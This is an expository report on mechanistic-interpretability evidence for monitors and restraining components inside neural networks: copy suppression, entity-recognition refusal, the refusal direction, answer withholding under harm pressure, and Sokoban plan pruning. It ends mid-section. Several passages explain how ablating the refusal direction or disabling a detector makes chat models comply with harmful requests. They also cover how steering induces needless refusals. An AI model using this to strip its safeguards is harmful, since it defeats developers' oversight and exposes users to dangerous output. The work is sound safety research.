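# Internal monitors and restraining components in learned AI agents

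## What counts as an internal monitor or restraining component

A monitor reads the state or output of a system and registers whether something is wrong. A restraining component is a part of a system whose activity reduces or blocks another part's effect on the system's behavior. Engineers and psychologists have long used both ideas. Learned AI agents are programs that choose their moves, commands or words by running a trained neural network, and researchers have not settled whether these networks contain parts that monitor and restrain other parts.

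Whether a learned agent contains an internal monitor or restraining component is an empirical question, because nobody wrote such parts in by hand. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, note that developers design only the training process and in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms the network learns. Some learned behavior looks like restraint, and the most studied case is refusal. For example, a language model will explain how a lock works but decline to explain how to make a nerve agent. Whatever causes the model to decline could be a distinct part that a researcher can find and switch off, or a small change spread over everything the model computes.

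### The parts of a transformer

Most of the evidence comes from language models, and nearly all of those are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vector passes through a stack of layers, each with an attention block and a feed-forward block, and each block adds its result to the vector. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, write the work of layer $l$ as two additions, leaving out a normalisation step:

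$$x^{\text{mid}} = x^{l} + h_{\text{attn}}(x^{l}), \qquad x^{l+1} = x^{\text{mid}} + h_{\text{ffn}}(x^{\text{mid}})$$

The running total $x$ is the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts it into a score, called a logit, for each possible next token. A higher logit means a higher probability.

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. Whatever a layer adds to the stream stays there unless a later layer deletes it. While the model is processing a token, a restraining component in a late layer therefore cannot stop an early layer from writing to the stream, but it can add something that cancels what the early layer wrote or changes what subsequent layers do.

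An attention block contains several attention heads that run in parallel, each copying information from some token positions to others. One set of a head's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) determines which tokens it attends to, and another set determines what it copies from them. A neuron in the feed-forward block has input weights and output weights. It becomes active when the stream matches its input weights, and then adds its output weights to the stream in proportion to how active it is. This architecture has no place reserved for a veto, but a single neuron would act as a small one if its input weights matched signs of danger and its output weights pushed against going ahead.

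Sharkey and colleagues report that single neurons and attention heads tend to respond to several unrelated things, so a network does not divide neatly into its architectural units. The usual explanation is that networks represent more concepts than they have neurons by giving each concept a direction in the space of activations (the numbers that components produce while the model runs). Researchers call such a direction a feature when it seems to stand for something. To find features, they often train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the activations of a frozen model as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. According to Zhang and colleagues, the dictionary typically has 16 to 128 times as many entries as the model's activation vector has dimensions.

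The word "component" here covers any part of a network that a researcher can intervene on separately, whether a neuron, an attention head, a layer, a feature or a direction. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) uses it more narrowly, for a place where computation happens, and treats a feature as a hypothesis about a variable that the model uses. The distinction matters because finding a direction that tracks danger does not by itself identify the parts of the network that compute that signal or respond to it.

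### Probing, ablating, patching and steering

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a network's activations to predict some property, such as whether a request is harmful. It does not change the network. A probe that scores well shows that the activations contain the information. Sharkey and colleagues call this a correlation; the network may not use the information.

Ablating a component means setting its output to zero or to its average value, to remove its contribution, and measuring what changes. If a model stops refusing when one attention head is ablated, its refusals depended on that head, at least on the prompts tested.

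Activation patching replaces a component's activation in one run with its value from another run. In an example from *PatchLens* (2026), a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The experimenter runs the Colosseum prompt again, but overwrites the activation at one layer and position with the one from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer moves towards "Paris", that activation carried the information that distinguishes the two prompts; otherwise, the information was elsewhere. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) lists other names for the technique, including causal tracing and interchange intervention.

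Ablation and patching are really one operation with different replacement values. Let $F$ be some output of interest, say the logit of one token, and let $o$ be a component's activation. The experimenter forces $o$ to a new value $\tilde{o}$, holds everything else fixed at that point, and records

$$\Delta F(o) = F(\text{do}(o \leftarrow \tilde{o})) - F(o)$$

In ablation $\tilde{o}$ is zero or an average, and in patching it comes from a different input. Either way, we can learn only a limited amount from the resulting number. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) describes patching as a method for testing whether a specific activation contributes to a difference in behaviour. Showing that it does would not explain how the model produces that behaviour.

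Steering adds a chosen direction to the activations while the model runs. *Negative Before Positive* (2026) explains that researchers usually build this direction by recording activations under two opposed conditions and taking the difference. Adding the difference pushes the model towards one of the conditions on any input, even one unrelated to either.

### Four tests for an internal restrainer

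With these tools it is possible to state what someone would have to show before calling part of a network an internal restrainer.

- Reading: the component's activity depends on the state of another part of the network.
- Effect: changing the component changes how much that other part influences the output.
- Condition: the component restrains in some situations and leaves the other part alone in the rest.
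- Removal: when a researcher takes the component out, the ability it was restraining is still there and works.

The removal test separates restraint from inability. A model that never learned chemistry, or whose developers trained that knowledge away, will not describe a synthesis, and no ablation will make it do so. Such a model is safe in this respect, perhaps safer than one that only withholds the description, but it has no restraining component.

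A component can pass the reading test without affecting what the agent does. For example, a feature in the middle of a network may become more active whenever a request is dangerous, but if no later layer uses it, it monitors danger without being able to act on it. The same is true of a probe whose output only goes into a log file, and of a strongly active feature that a later layer cancels. Zhang and colleagues raise this last possibility when they warn against assuming that large activations are important.

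Restraint can also occur without monitoring. Training might lower the logit for some action by a constant amount on every input, or an engineer might add a steering vector at every token. Either change makes the action rarer, but neither meets the reading or condition criterion, because both apply regardless of what the model is processing. A practical drawback is that they apply the same restraint in harmless cases as in harmful ones.

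Some components are borderline cases. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that certain neurons and attention heads read what another layer has written to the residual stream and write its negative, which frees the space for other uses. Such components meet the reading and effect criteria, but it is unclear whether they meet the condition criterion, because Elhage and colleagues left open whether the deletion is routine or happens only in some cases.

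Papers use the words "gate" and "veto" loosely. In this report, a gate is a component whose state determines whether a later process runs. Some papers use the word for a component that starts the process, and others for one that blocks it. A veto is restraint strong enough to stop an action regardless of the other components' outputs, which is much stronger than any of the four tests requires.

### A toy example

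If an agent has only two options, "act" and "refuse", and the rest of the network gives them logits of 3 and 0, the agent acts about 95% of the time.

A default-off restraint is inactive until something switches it on. For example, it might add −5 to an agent's score for "act" only when a danger detector fires. A default-on restraint applies at full strength unless there is evidence that acting is fine. It might add −5(1 − k) to the same score, where k measures that evidence on a scale from 0 to 1.

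| Design | Detector | Added to "act" | Logit of "act" | Chance of acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default-off | silent | 0 | 3 | 95% |
| Default-off | fires | −5 | −2 | 12% |
| Default-on | k = 1 | 0 | 3 | 95% |
| Default-on | k = 0.7 | −1.5 | 1.5 | 82% |
| Default-on | k = 0 | −5 | −2 | 12% |
| Default-off, detector lost | never fires | 0 | 3 | 95% on every input |
| Default-on, detector lost | k stays at 0 | −5 | −2 | 12% on every input |

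The two designs behave identically on clear cases. (In the default-on design, the two logits are equal at k = 0.4.) If the agent always takes the option with the higher logit, removing the detector makes the default-off agent act every time and the default-on agent refuse every time. Disabling the detector therefore helps an attacker only against the default-off design. The drawback of the default-on design is that the agent also refuses in harmless situations where the evidence for k is missing.

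The default-off restrainer passes all four tests. It reads the detector, it lowers the logit of "act" from 3 to −2, it does so only when the detector fires, and removing it returns the logit to 3 without damaging anything. A patching experiment would also find it. If we overwrite the detector's state during a harmless request with its state from a dangerous one, the agent refuses the harmless request.

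The result depends on which piece the experimenter removes and what value replaces it. Both agents act on everything if the −5 itself is removed, but they behave differently if only the detector is removed. Suppose k averages 0.7 over the experiment's prompts, and the experimenter replaces k with this average instead of with zero. The logit of "act" is then 1.5 on every input, so the default-on agent acts on everything and looks exactly like a default-off agent that has lost its detector.

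Neither design can guarantee that the agent won't act. If the rest of the network gave "act" a logit of 6, subtracting the full 5 would leave it at 1, and the agent would act about 73% of the time. A large enough logit can outweigh any fixed subtraction. Multiplying by zero would work better, and transformers can multiply signals. Attention weights scale what a head copies, and Zhang and colleagues note that many current models have feed-forward blocks in which one vector scales another, element by element. But zeroing one path leaves the others open, because every block writes to the same stream.

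### Minsky's censors and the B-brain

The idea that a mind needs parts that restrain other parts was in artificial intelligence long before transformers. Marvin Minsky took it from Freud's account of jokes and made it more mechanical. *Jokes and the Logic of the Cognitive Unconscious* (Minsky, 1980) distinguishes two kinds of censor. One suppresses a bad idea after it occurs. The other learns to recognise the states that usually come before the bad idea, which Minsky called its precursors, and steers away from them so that the idea never occurs. The second kind is harder to build because it needs a short-term memory for what has just happened and a long-term memory for what it has learned, and the list of precursors can become very long.

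In *The Society of Mind* (1986), Minsky gave the two kinds separate names. In the section *Suppressors*, a suppressor is an agent that acts once the idea is there ("Stop thinking that!"), and "censor" now means only the kind that acts earlier ("Don't even begin to think that!"). Suppressors waste time because the mind has to back up and find an alternative. Censors avoid this delay but need more memory. The section *Censors* explains that the further back a censor acts, the more routes to the unwanted state it has to recognise, and the memory it needs grows exponentially. In a transformer, a suppressor corresponds roughly to a late component that pushes down an action the network is about to take, like the −5 in the toy example. A censor would sit in earlier layers and would have to recognise far more.

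Minsky's censors are off by default and activate only when they detect a pattern they have learned. He also thought that censors and suppressors must sometimes be suppressed themselves, because a planner who heeds every objection never produces even a rough plan. This is the closest he came to describing a restraint that other evidence can lift.

Minsky's version of the monitor is the B-brain. An A-brain's inputs and outputs connect to the world, while a B-brain's connect only to A. B can detect when A is going in circles or getting lost in detail, and redirect it. In the section *B-Brains*, Minsky compared B to a management consultant, who can judge a client's way of working without knowing the client's trade, because B need not understand what A is working on. He recognized that B may interrupt A when it has to add up a long column of numbers, mistaking the work for a pointless loop, which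 would now be called a false alarm. He also warned that the whole system might become unstable if A and B watch each other too closely.

In *From Pain to Suffering*, a draft chapter of his last book, Minsky (2005) explains why a mind might add restrainers instead of unlearning a mistake. Other behaviour may depend on the connections that produced the mistake, so cutting them can do damage that nobody foresees. It is often safer to leave a working part as it is and add something that intervenes in the cases where it fails. The argument carries over to neural networks fairly well, and it gives some reason to expect training to produce restraint on top of an ability that stays intact, though it does not show that training does so.

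Minsky (1994) had no experiments to offer in *Negative Expertise* because, as he wrote, knowledge of what not to do "never appears in behavior". An observer sees only that the mistake does not happen. With a neural network, researchers can get around this by removing the suspected restraining component and observing what the agent then does.

### Three arrangements and four positions

Restraint can enter an agent in three ways. It can emerge in a single network through ordinary training, without anyone specifying a monitor. Developers can train a monitor jointly with the agent, meaning that the monitor's training also changes the agent or that the two share weights. Or they can train the monitor separately and leave the agent's weights unchanged. This distinction depends on how the monitor is trained, not on where it is located, so a probe that reads the middle layers of a frozen model is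 a separately trained monitor even though all its information comes from inside the model.

Researchers who have thought about these arrangements take four positions, which do not all exclude one another:

- Networks learn restraining components of their own accord, and these are separate enough for researchers to find them and switch them off.
- Restraint is spread through the network, and the single head or direction that an experiment turns up is only a part of it or a handle on it.
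- Developers should not rely on a monitor that they train together with the agent, because the training that shapes the monitor also shapes what the monitor watches.
- Developers should design the restraint as a separate part, and not hope that training will supply one.

Whether restraint is separable or spread out is an empirical question, and the answer may well depend on the size of the model. *How Alignment Routes* (2026) compared four pairs of smaller and larger models, each pair from the same generation. In every pair, the strongest effect from intervening on a single attention head was weaker in the larger model. Patching remained informative even where the effects of single heads had faded, which fits a mechanism that still exists in large models but no longer depends on one head.

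The other two positions are about what to build and what to trust. Someone could accept that networks learn well-defined restraining components and still refuse to rely on them.

The call for separate design has the longest history. In *Negative Expertise*, Minsky doubted that one large, uniform network could learn everything a mind needs, because he expected it to accumulate connections until oscillations or instabilities paralysed it. He wanted decoupled parts, with machinery built in from the start to keep each one from getting stuck. Transformers are fairly uniform networks and have learned a great deal without such paralysis, so this reason for separate design now looks weak.

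## The case that networks learn separable restraining components

The argument for this view rests on examples. In trained networks that nobody had built a restrainer into, researchers have found something that lowers the effect of another part, and have changed the network's behaviour by intervening on this restraining part. The best-documented examples come from a small language model from 2019, several later chat models and a network that plays a puzzle game. They differ a good deal in how separate the restraining part is from the rest of the network.

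### Copy suppression in GPT-2 small

A word that has appeared once in a text is more likely to appear again, so language models learn to copy from their context. Sometimes they copy too much. Given "All's fair in love and", the earlier layers of GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019, favour "love" as the next word. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, traced how a single attention head works against this error. The mechanism has three steps:

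1. Components in earlier layers predict a token that already appears in the context.
2. The head (number 7 in layer 10) attends back to the place where that token appeared.
3. The head adds a vector to the residual stream that lowers the token's logit.

With "love" pushed down, "war" becomes more probable.

McDougall and colleagues worked out much of the head's mechanism from its weights, whereas many claims about a component's function rest on a narrow set of prompts. For each token in the vocabulary, they calculated how the head would change every logit if it attended only to that token. For 84.7% of tokens, the attended token was among the ten whose logits the head lowered most. They then calculated which token the head would attend to most when the residual stream predicted a given token. For 95.7% of the vocabulary, it was the predicted token itself. Both calculations simplify the head's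 inputs, and the researchers acknowledge that the second does not fully match how the head behaves on real text.

They therefore also tested the explanation on ordinary web text, by deleting everything the head does except copy suppression. If copy suppression were the head's whole job, this would change nothing. They measured the change in the model's predictions with the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another, and compared it with the change from removing the head's direct effect altogether:

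$$1 - \frac{\bar{D}_{\text{only copy suppression left}}}{\bar{D}_{\text{head removed}}} = 76.9\%$$

So copy suppression accounts for roughly three quarters of what this head does, which is an unusually complete account of one component.

The layer-10 head passes all four tests. The evidence on reading comes from sentences in which John and Mary go to a shop and Mary hands milk to someone the model has to name. The model supplies "John". Three heads in an earlier layer copy "John" to the output, while the layer-10 head and a similar one in layer 11 push it down. When the researchers ablated the three copying heads, the two suppressing heads attended less to "John" and pushed it down less, so their suppression depends on what the copying heads do. The layer-10 head has an effect because it lowers the token's logit, and it is conditional because it needs a token that the model predicts and has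 already seen. Removing it leaves the copying it suppressed intact, although the layer-11 head often takes over some of the suppression.

This restraint is weak, though. In the John and Mary sentences, the two heads push down "John", which is the right answer, but not far enough to change the model's top prediction. The head responds when the model is about to copy a token, whether or not copying is a mistake. On average, the model still does better with the head. Without the head's direct effect, GPT-2 small goes from slightly overconfident to slightly underconfident in its predictions.

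McDougall and colleagues don't know why training produces such heads, though curbing overconfidence is one of three explanations they consider. They found signs of copy suppression in GPT-2 medium and, more weakly, in Pythia, a family of open research models, but they had no detailed account of how it works there. The head in GPT-2 small is among the best evidence that ordinary training can produce a separable restraining component. But it restrains a habit of word prediction, which leaves open whether anything similar governs what a model agrees to do.

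### Declining to answer about unknown things

If a user asks a chat model when a made-up athlete was born, the model can decline to answer or invent a date. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied what determines which response Claude 3.5 Haiku gives. Anthropic released Haiku, a small commercial model, in October 2024. The researchers built a replacement model that substitutes 30 million features, which are easier to interpret, for the neurons in the feed-forward blocks. They used it to graph which features affect which others on a given prompt. Because these graphs are only hypotheses about the original model, the researchers tested them by inhibiting groups of features in Claude itself and observing the effects.

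The restraint they found consists of features that represent being unable to answer. These features are active by default, and features that respond to familiar people and things turn them off. This is the default-on design from the toy example, with recognition of the entity as k. A question about a famous athlete makes k large, which lifts the restraint and lets the model answer. An unfamiliar name leaves k near zero, so the restraint stays on and the model responds that it doesn't know.

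The circuit also suggests an explanation for hallucination, the confident invention of facts. Lindsey and colleagues propose that many hallucinations happen when the restraint wrongly switches off. Suppose a name is common enough in the training data to count as familiar, but the model never learned the date that the user wants. Recognizing the name switches off the restraint, and the rest of the network produces a plausible continuation, as it does for any question. In the toy example, too, partial evidence was enough for the agent to act most of the time. If this is right, invented answers should be most common for half-familiar names and less common for completely unknown ones. The restraint can also wrongly stay on, so that the model declines a question it could have answered.

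How far this generalises is uncertain. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from the method on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they describe their published cases as existence proofs from a biased sample. The replacement model also uses the original model's attention patterns unchanged, so it can't show why a head attends to one token more than another. Part of this restraint seems to operate through those patterns.

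*Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), by Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, fills some of that gap. They worked with Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google, and looked for directions that distinguish familiar from unfamiliar entities. They first asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. An entity counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. For each feature of a sparse autoencoder they then took the share of unknown entities on which the feature was active and subtracted the share of known ones:

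$$s^{\text{unknown}} = f^{\text{unknown}} - f^{\text{known}}$$

Features were selected for the highest minimum score across the four kinds of entity, because a feature could score well on films alone. The best features were in the middle layers. One was active on the invented player Wilson Brown and inactive on LeBron James, and another did the reverse.

The sparse autoencoders were trained on the base model, which had not been fine-tuned for conversation, but Ferrando and colleagues used the directions to steer the chat model. They asked the smaller Gemma 2 chat model 100 questions about unknown entities, and it declined some of them without steering. Adding the unknown-entity direction made it decline nearly all of them. When they removed that direction from everything the model could write to its residual stream, refusals fell sharply. Adding the same direction also made the model decline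 a question about a well-known basketball player, and adding the known-entity direction made it invent facts about Wilson Brown.

The removal result is more telling than the addition result. To get near-total refusal, the researchers added a vector about twice as long as the residual stream vector, which may produce states that the model never enters on its own, though they did compare this with adding equally large vectors along random features. Removing the direction adds nothing foreign, and the drop in refusals indicates that the model was relying on it. The effects were weaker in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma and in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

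Ferrando and colleagues also studied how the direction affects later parts of the network. Some late attention heads attend to the last token of an entity's name and copy an attribute, such as a film's director, to the position where the answer begins. These heads attend more to known entities than to unknown ones. Adding the unknown-entity direction at the name reduced this attention, even for entities that the model knew, and adding the known-entity direction increased it. The unknown-entity direction therefore acts earlier than copy suppression, which pushes down an answer that has already formed. It makes the fact less likely to reach the answer position, so in Minsky's terms it is closer to a censor than to a suppressor.

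The directions already existed in the base model, and Ferrando and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning repurposed them, so it probably did not have to build a detector of unfamiliar names. The developers wanted the behaviour, and Google's report on Gemma 2 mentions training data that encourages refusals in order to reduce hallucination. But nobody specified that those refusals should depend on this direction. This makes it more plausible that restrainers emerge without anyone designing them, since training only has to connect an existing detector to a new response.

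This restraint clearly passes two of the four tests, effect and condition. The reading test is less certain, because the direction may track how familiar a name is rather than whether the network can retrieve facts about the entity. The removal test gives an odd result, because without the restraint the network invents an answer to a question about an unknown player, having no true answer to give. The restraint holds back the ability to produce a fluent answer, and that ability is intact.

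The Gemma results are compatible with both a default-off design, in which a detector of unknown entities switches refusal on, and the default-on circuit in Claude. As in the toy example, only removing the detector would tell the two designs apart, and it isn't clear whether the unknown-entity direction acts as the detector or the restraint. The two models may also differ in design.

Not every internal sign of a likely error leads a model to hold back. Ferrando and colleagues examined questions that a Gemma chat model answered rather than refused. They found a feature whose activity before the answer separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 73.2, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect.

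### Refusing harmful requests

Most people who talk about a model's restraints mean its refusal of dangerous requests. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. In each model, they found one direction in the residual stream that distinguishes harmful instructions from harmless ones and controls whether the model refuses.

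Without intervention, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions. Removing the direction made them refuse far fewer and often give harmful answers. Adding it made them refuse harmless instructions too. One Gemma model declined to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful". These results suggest that the direction is both necessary and sufficient for refusal.

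The removal test provides the strongest evidence for this case. Once the direction was removed, the models wrote coherent harmful answers, and their other abilities hardly changed. Safety training had evidently left the dangerous abilities in place and added something that blocked them, as one would expect from Minsky's argument about repairing a mind by addition. The direction also passes the condition test, since it is much stronger on harmful requests than on harmless ones.

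It is harder to show that this signal passes the tests of reading and effect. Both tests concern how one part of a network acts on another, and the interventions by Arditi and colleagues do not identify which heads and neurons compute the signal or which ones it restrains. Later work that divides refusal between a gate and a set of amplifiers partly identifies them.

The claim that refusal depends on a single direction also needs some qualification. When the researchers removed the direction but kept each developer's default instructions, the largest Qwen model complied with 78% of 159 harmful requests, while the largest Llama-2 model complied with only 4.4%. Something in Llama-2 was still preventing compliance, and further analysis suggested that the wording of the instructions did not fully explain the gap between the two families. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026)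 reports distinct directions for different kinds of refusal, with a shared core.

### Withheld answers under harm pressure

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describe a case in which researchers could see more of the mechanism between the signal and the behaviour. They wrote 129 multiple-choice questions with two options each and put them to Claude 3.5 Haiku, which answered every one correctly. Then they added a sentence before each question suggesting that the user meant to do harm with the answer. The model still picked an option rather than declining, but its accuracy fell to 48.1%.

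This could happen in several ways. The harmful context might change which answer the network represents as true. It might let the network select the right answer and then flip that answer in a late layer. Or it might keep the network from selecting the right answer at all.

The researchers could check the first possibility because Claude has a feature that is active on correct answers. Under harm pressure the feature was weaker overall, but in 93% of cases it was still more active on the correct option than on the incorrect one, so the information was still there. Late flipping didn't explain the result either, because the heads that normally select the answer were no longer attending reliably to the correct option. The interference had to occur at or before those heads.

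An attention head decides where to attend by comparing a query, computed at the current position, with a key at each earlier position. A good match gives a high score, and the head copies more from that position. On an ordinary question, the query contains a feature for needing an answer, the key at the correct option contains the correct-answer feature, and the two match well. Under harm pressure two more features come in. The keys carry features that detect harm, and the query carries a feature that the researchers call "refuse and redirect", because in other text it is active where the model turns a harmful request towards something safer. These match negatively. Leaving out everything else, the score for the correct option is something like this:

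$$\text{score} \approx \underbrace{q_{\text{need answer}} \cdot k_{\text{correct}}}_{\text{positive}} + \underbrace{q_{\text{refuse}} \cdot k_{\text{harm}}}_{\text{negative}}$$

At one such head, the negative match was 3.4 standard deviations below the average for 1,000 random pairs of features. The refusal feature had almost no interaction with the correct-answer feature, so the network was turning attention away from harmful material that happened to contain the correct answer, not suppressing the answer because it was correct.

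This also fits the score of 48.1%, which is close to the 50% expected from guessing between two options. A network that identified the right answer and deliberately gave the other would score close to zero, so strategic deception is a poor description of the behaviour as a whole. The restraint interferes with the selection, so the two options receive similar attention.

In the decisive experiment, the researchers reduced the refusal feature, and accuracy returned to 93%. They got the same result by changing only the queries of some heads in the middle layers. On these questions, the mechanism passes all four tests. It depends on harm features computed elsewhere, it reduces what the answer-selecting heads can do, it acts when the context is harmful, and the ability to answer returns when the refusal feature is removed. It also shows how a transformer can restrain a process by blocking its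 input rather than by subtracting from an action's logit at the end. Ferrando and colleagues saw much the same in the heads that retrieve facts.

The harm-detection feature was harder to control. Suppressing it on the correct option did not reliably restore the answer. Raising it on the incorrect option brought accuracy up to 81%, but the researchers had to intervene in more layers, and earlier ones. They suggest that the assessment of harm may be spread over many layers before it reaches the refusal feature. If so, intervening at a single point can switch off the network's restraint but not its monitor.

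Anthropic asks readers to treat these findings like early experiments shared at a lab meeting. The results concern one model and one artificial task, though the researchers found similar interactions when users describe medical symptoms and ask for a diagnosis, and when users ask for help with fraud. Harm pressure didn't affect the base model, which answered every question correctly, so the behaviour appeared after pretraining. The researchers can't say whether fine-tuning built the mechanism or extended an existing one.

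### Dropped plans in a Sokoban network

These networks are all transformers trained on text, and the chat models among them were also trained on when to refuse. A game-playing agent can be used to test whether restraint emerges without text or refusal training. In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes around a grid with walls until every box sits on a target. Boxes can't be pulled, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable.

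Two groups studied agents of the same design, a three-layer recurrent network that runs three times before each move and carries its internal state forward. It learned by trial and error from rewards, without being given a planning procedure or a model of how moves change the board. The network's state is a stack of grids, called channels, that line up with the squares of the level.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained probes to predict, for each square, whether the agent would later push a box off it and which way. Together, these predictions form a plan. As qualitative evidence, they describe several levels in which the agent began to plan an obvious route for a box, then switched to a longer one when the obvious route could not work. To show that the plans affect behavior, they built levels with a short route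 and a long one, and added the activation direction that represents "never" to the squares of the short route. They also added the activation direction for the first step of the long route. Depending on the layer, the agent then took the long route in 90% to 99% of levels when the routes were for the agent itself, and in 56% to 81% when they were for a box. Adding random directions instead worked in at most about 34% of levels.

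A mark against a square can keep the agent off a route, but here the researchers supplied the mark. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) shows where the network produces its own. Many of the network's channels each represent one direction of movement, and a high value on a square means that a box there will move in that direction. Small sets of weights, called plan extension kernels, lengthen a path by about a square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Where a path runs into a wall, the channel takes a negative value. The kernels spread negative values as well as positive ones, so the negative value travels back along the path and erases it.

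In one level, the plan grew backwards from a target, reached a fork, continued straight up, turned at a wall and ran into another wall. The negative value from the second wall spread back and weakened the network's choice at the fork. The network then switched to the other branch, which led to the solution. When the researchers forced the values at the wall to be positive, the network did not backtrack and drew a path straight through the wall.

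They repeated this intervention on cases from 512 levels in which part of a plan had faded abruptly next to a negative square. Making the negative value positive stopped the fading in 85.1% of cases for channels that hold long-term plans, but in only 48.9% for channels that hold the next few moves. Taufeeque and colleagues attribute the lower figure to negative values having other functions in the short-term channels.

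One of those jobs is competition between directions. At any square, the short-term channels for different directions inhibit one another, so the strongest suppresses the rest. In a level with two equally good routes, one normally wins within a couple of steps, but both stayed active after the researchers cut the connections between the two channels. These inhibitory connections appeared within the first 1% of training, and most of the four other networks the researchers trained from different random starting points developed the same pattern.

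Pruning passes the four tests reasonably well. The negative signal acts on the path that reaches the obstacle, weakens that path, and arises where the path is blocked, and without the signal the path keeps extending. But the network repairs a plan as it builds it, and has no critic that inspects finished plans and rejects the bad ones. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, a 2024 study of the same kind of agent, found that the agent does not generate several plans, evaluate them and select the one with the highest predicted value.

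Some parts of the restraint are easier to separate than others. A researcher can find the negative values at the walls and flip them. The weights that carry those values backwards also build the agent's plans, so removing them would leave it unable to plan at all. The connections between competing directions are easier to remove than those weights, but they hold back whichever route is weaker at that moment, even if it is a good one.

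## The case that restraint is spread through the network

In the Sokoban network, the weights that erase a bad plan also build plans, so nobody can remove that restraint without losing the planning. People who hold the second position suspect that this is the usual case. On their view, "restrainer" is a name for something the whole network does. Similarly, a car's stability on a bend comes from its axles, tyres, springs and weight together, not from a separate stabiliser. Slashing a tyre would make the car unstable, but that wouldn't mean the tyre alone had kept it stable.

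The way networks learn gives some reason to expect restraint to be spread through them. Training adjusts very many weights at once, each by a small amount, in whatever direction improves the output, and nothing in that procedure favours putting a new behaviour in one place.

### Redundant, distributed and multiple mechanisms

"Spread" can mean at least three things, and the experiments give evidence about different ones. Suppose a model refuses whenever an internal refusal signal reaches 5, and various parts of the network contribute to this signal.

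| Arrangement | What the parts write | Signal after losing one part | Smallest removal that stops refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single | One part writes 10 | 0, complies | That part |
| Distributed | Ten parts write 1 each | 9, refuses | Any six parts |
| Redundant | A writes 10; B writes 10 only if A is silent | 10, refuses | A and B together |
| Multiple | A writes 10 for weapons requests, B writes 10 for privacy requests | Without A: 0 for weapons, 10 for privacy | A for weapons, B for privacy |

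In a distributed mechanism, every part does a share of the work. A redundant mechanism has a spare part that can do all of the work. With multiple mechanisms, each part handles different kinds of request, and none can replace another.

Removing one part at a time is a poor way to tell these models apart, because the distributed and redundant models both keep refusing. Removing two parts separates them, since the signal falls to 8 in the distributed model and to 0 in the redundant one. An experimenter who tests only weapons requests will mistake the model with multiple mechanisms for one with a single mechanism.

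An experimenter could also leave all the parts alone and set the signal to zero. That stops refusal in every row of the table, however many parts write to the signal. Much of the disagreement between the first two positions is about how much weight to give this fact.

### Withholding a known answer

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Forbidden Facts*, made an early attempt to count the parts of a network involved in restraint, using a task with no harmful content. They told Meta's Llama-2 chat models to complete sentences such as "The Golden Gate Bridge is in the state of" truthfully and in one word, without using a forbidden word. Forbidding "California" makes the model hold back the answer it would otherwise give, while forbidding "Florida" creates no conflict. On average, the odds of the model giving the right answer were more than 1,000 times lower when that answer was forbidden than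 when a wrong one was.

The last residual stream vector in the 7-billion-parameter model is the sum of 1,057 contributions: one from the initial embedding, 1,024 from attention heads and 32 from feed-forward blocks. Wang and colleagues took a run in which the right answer was allowed, replaced one contribution at a time with its value from a run in which that answer was forbidden, and measured how the odds of the right answer changed.

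The strongest head multiplied the odds of the right answer by about 0.43, and the twelfth strongest component by about 0.87. Matching the full suppression required swapping in the top 35 components together (28 heads and 7 feed-forward blocks). It required 36 components in the 13-billion-parameter model and 34 in the 70-billion-parameter model.

The 35 components have little in common, which counts against reading them as a separable restrainer, although they make up only about 3% of the total and could be called fairly compact. The strongest head gave 57% of its attention to the forbidden word, while the twelfth-ranked component, also a head, gave it 0.04%. One head outside the 35 attended to the forbidden word more than the twelfth-ranked component did, and had a slightly stronger tendency to suppress whatever it attended to. After what they call a moderate effort, Wang and colleagues could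 not fully work out how even one of the suppressing heads selects its target. They concluded that the mechanisms were closer to messy heuristics than to a simple algorithm.

The researchers supported this by changing the prompt. When the irrelevant word "floor" was forbidden, the model completed the bridge sentence with "California" 96.3% of the time. Describing the assistant as "from California" in the instructions lowered this to 17.7%, and "San Francisco" became the top answer. The suppressing heads had attended to "California" even though it was not forbidden.

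Wang and colleagues suggest two reasons their pessimistic conclusion might not hold. The first is that Llama-2 may not be very capable, and stronger models might use tidier mechanisms. The count of components stays steady from 7 to 70 billion parameters, which is mild evidence against this, though all three models belong to one generation. The second is that heads and feed-forward blocks may be the wrong units to count. Later work supports this explanation more than the first. Anthropic's researchers looked at features instead, and could restore most of the answers that Claude withheld under harm pressure by reducing one refusal feature.

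### The search for a refusal circuit

Daniel Tan searched for a refusal circuit, meaning a small set of components that together produce refusal, in the 2-billion-parameter chat version of Google's first Gemma model. In *Analysing the Refusal Circuit in Gemma 2b IT*, Tan calls the outcome a "largely negative result" and doubts that a crisp refusal circuit exists. The write-up is undated, but it builds on the June 2024 paper by Arditi and colleagues. Tan submitted it as an application to MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers.

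Tan used pairs of instructions that differ in one word, such as writing a manual for assembling a bomb and writing a manual for assembling a table. Refusals usually begin with "I", so Tan scored refusal as the logit of "I" minus the average of the other logits. The score was about 25 for the harmful instructions and 18 for the harmless ones. Tan then replaced activations from a run on a harmful instruction with those from a run on the matching harmless instruction.

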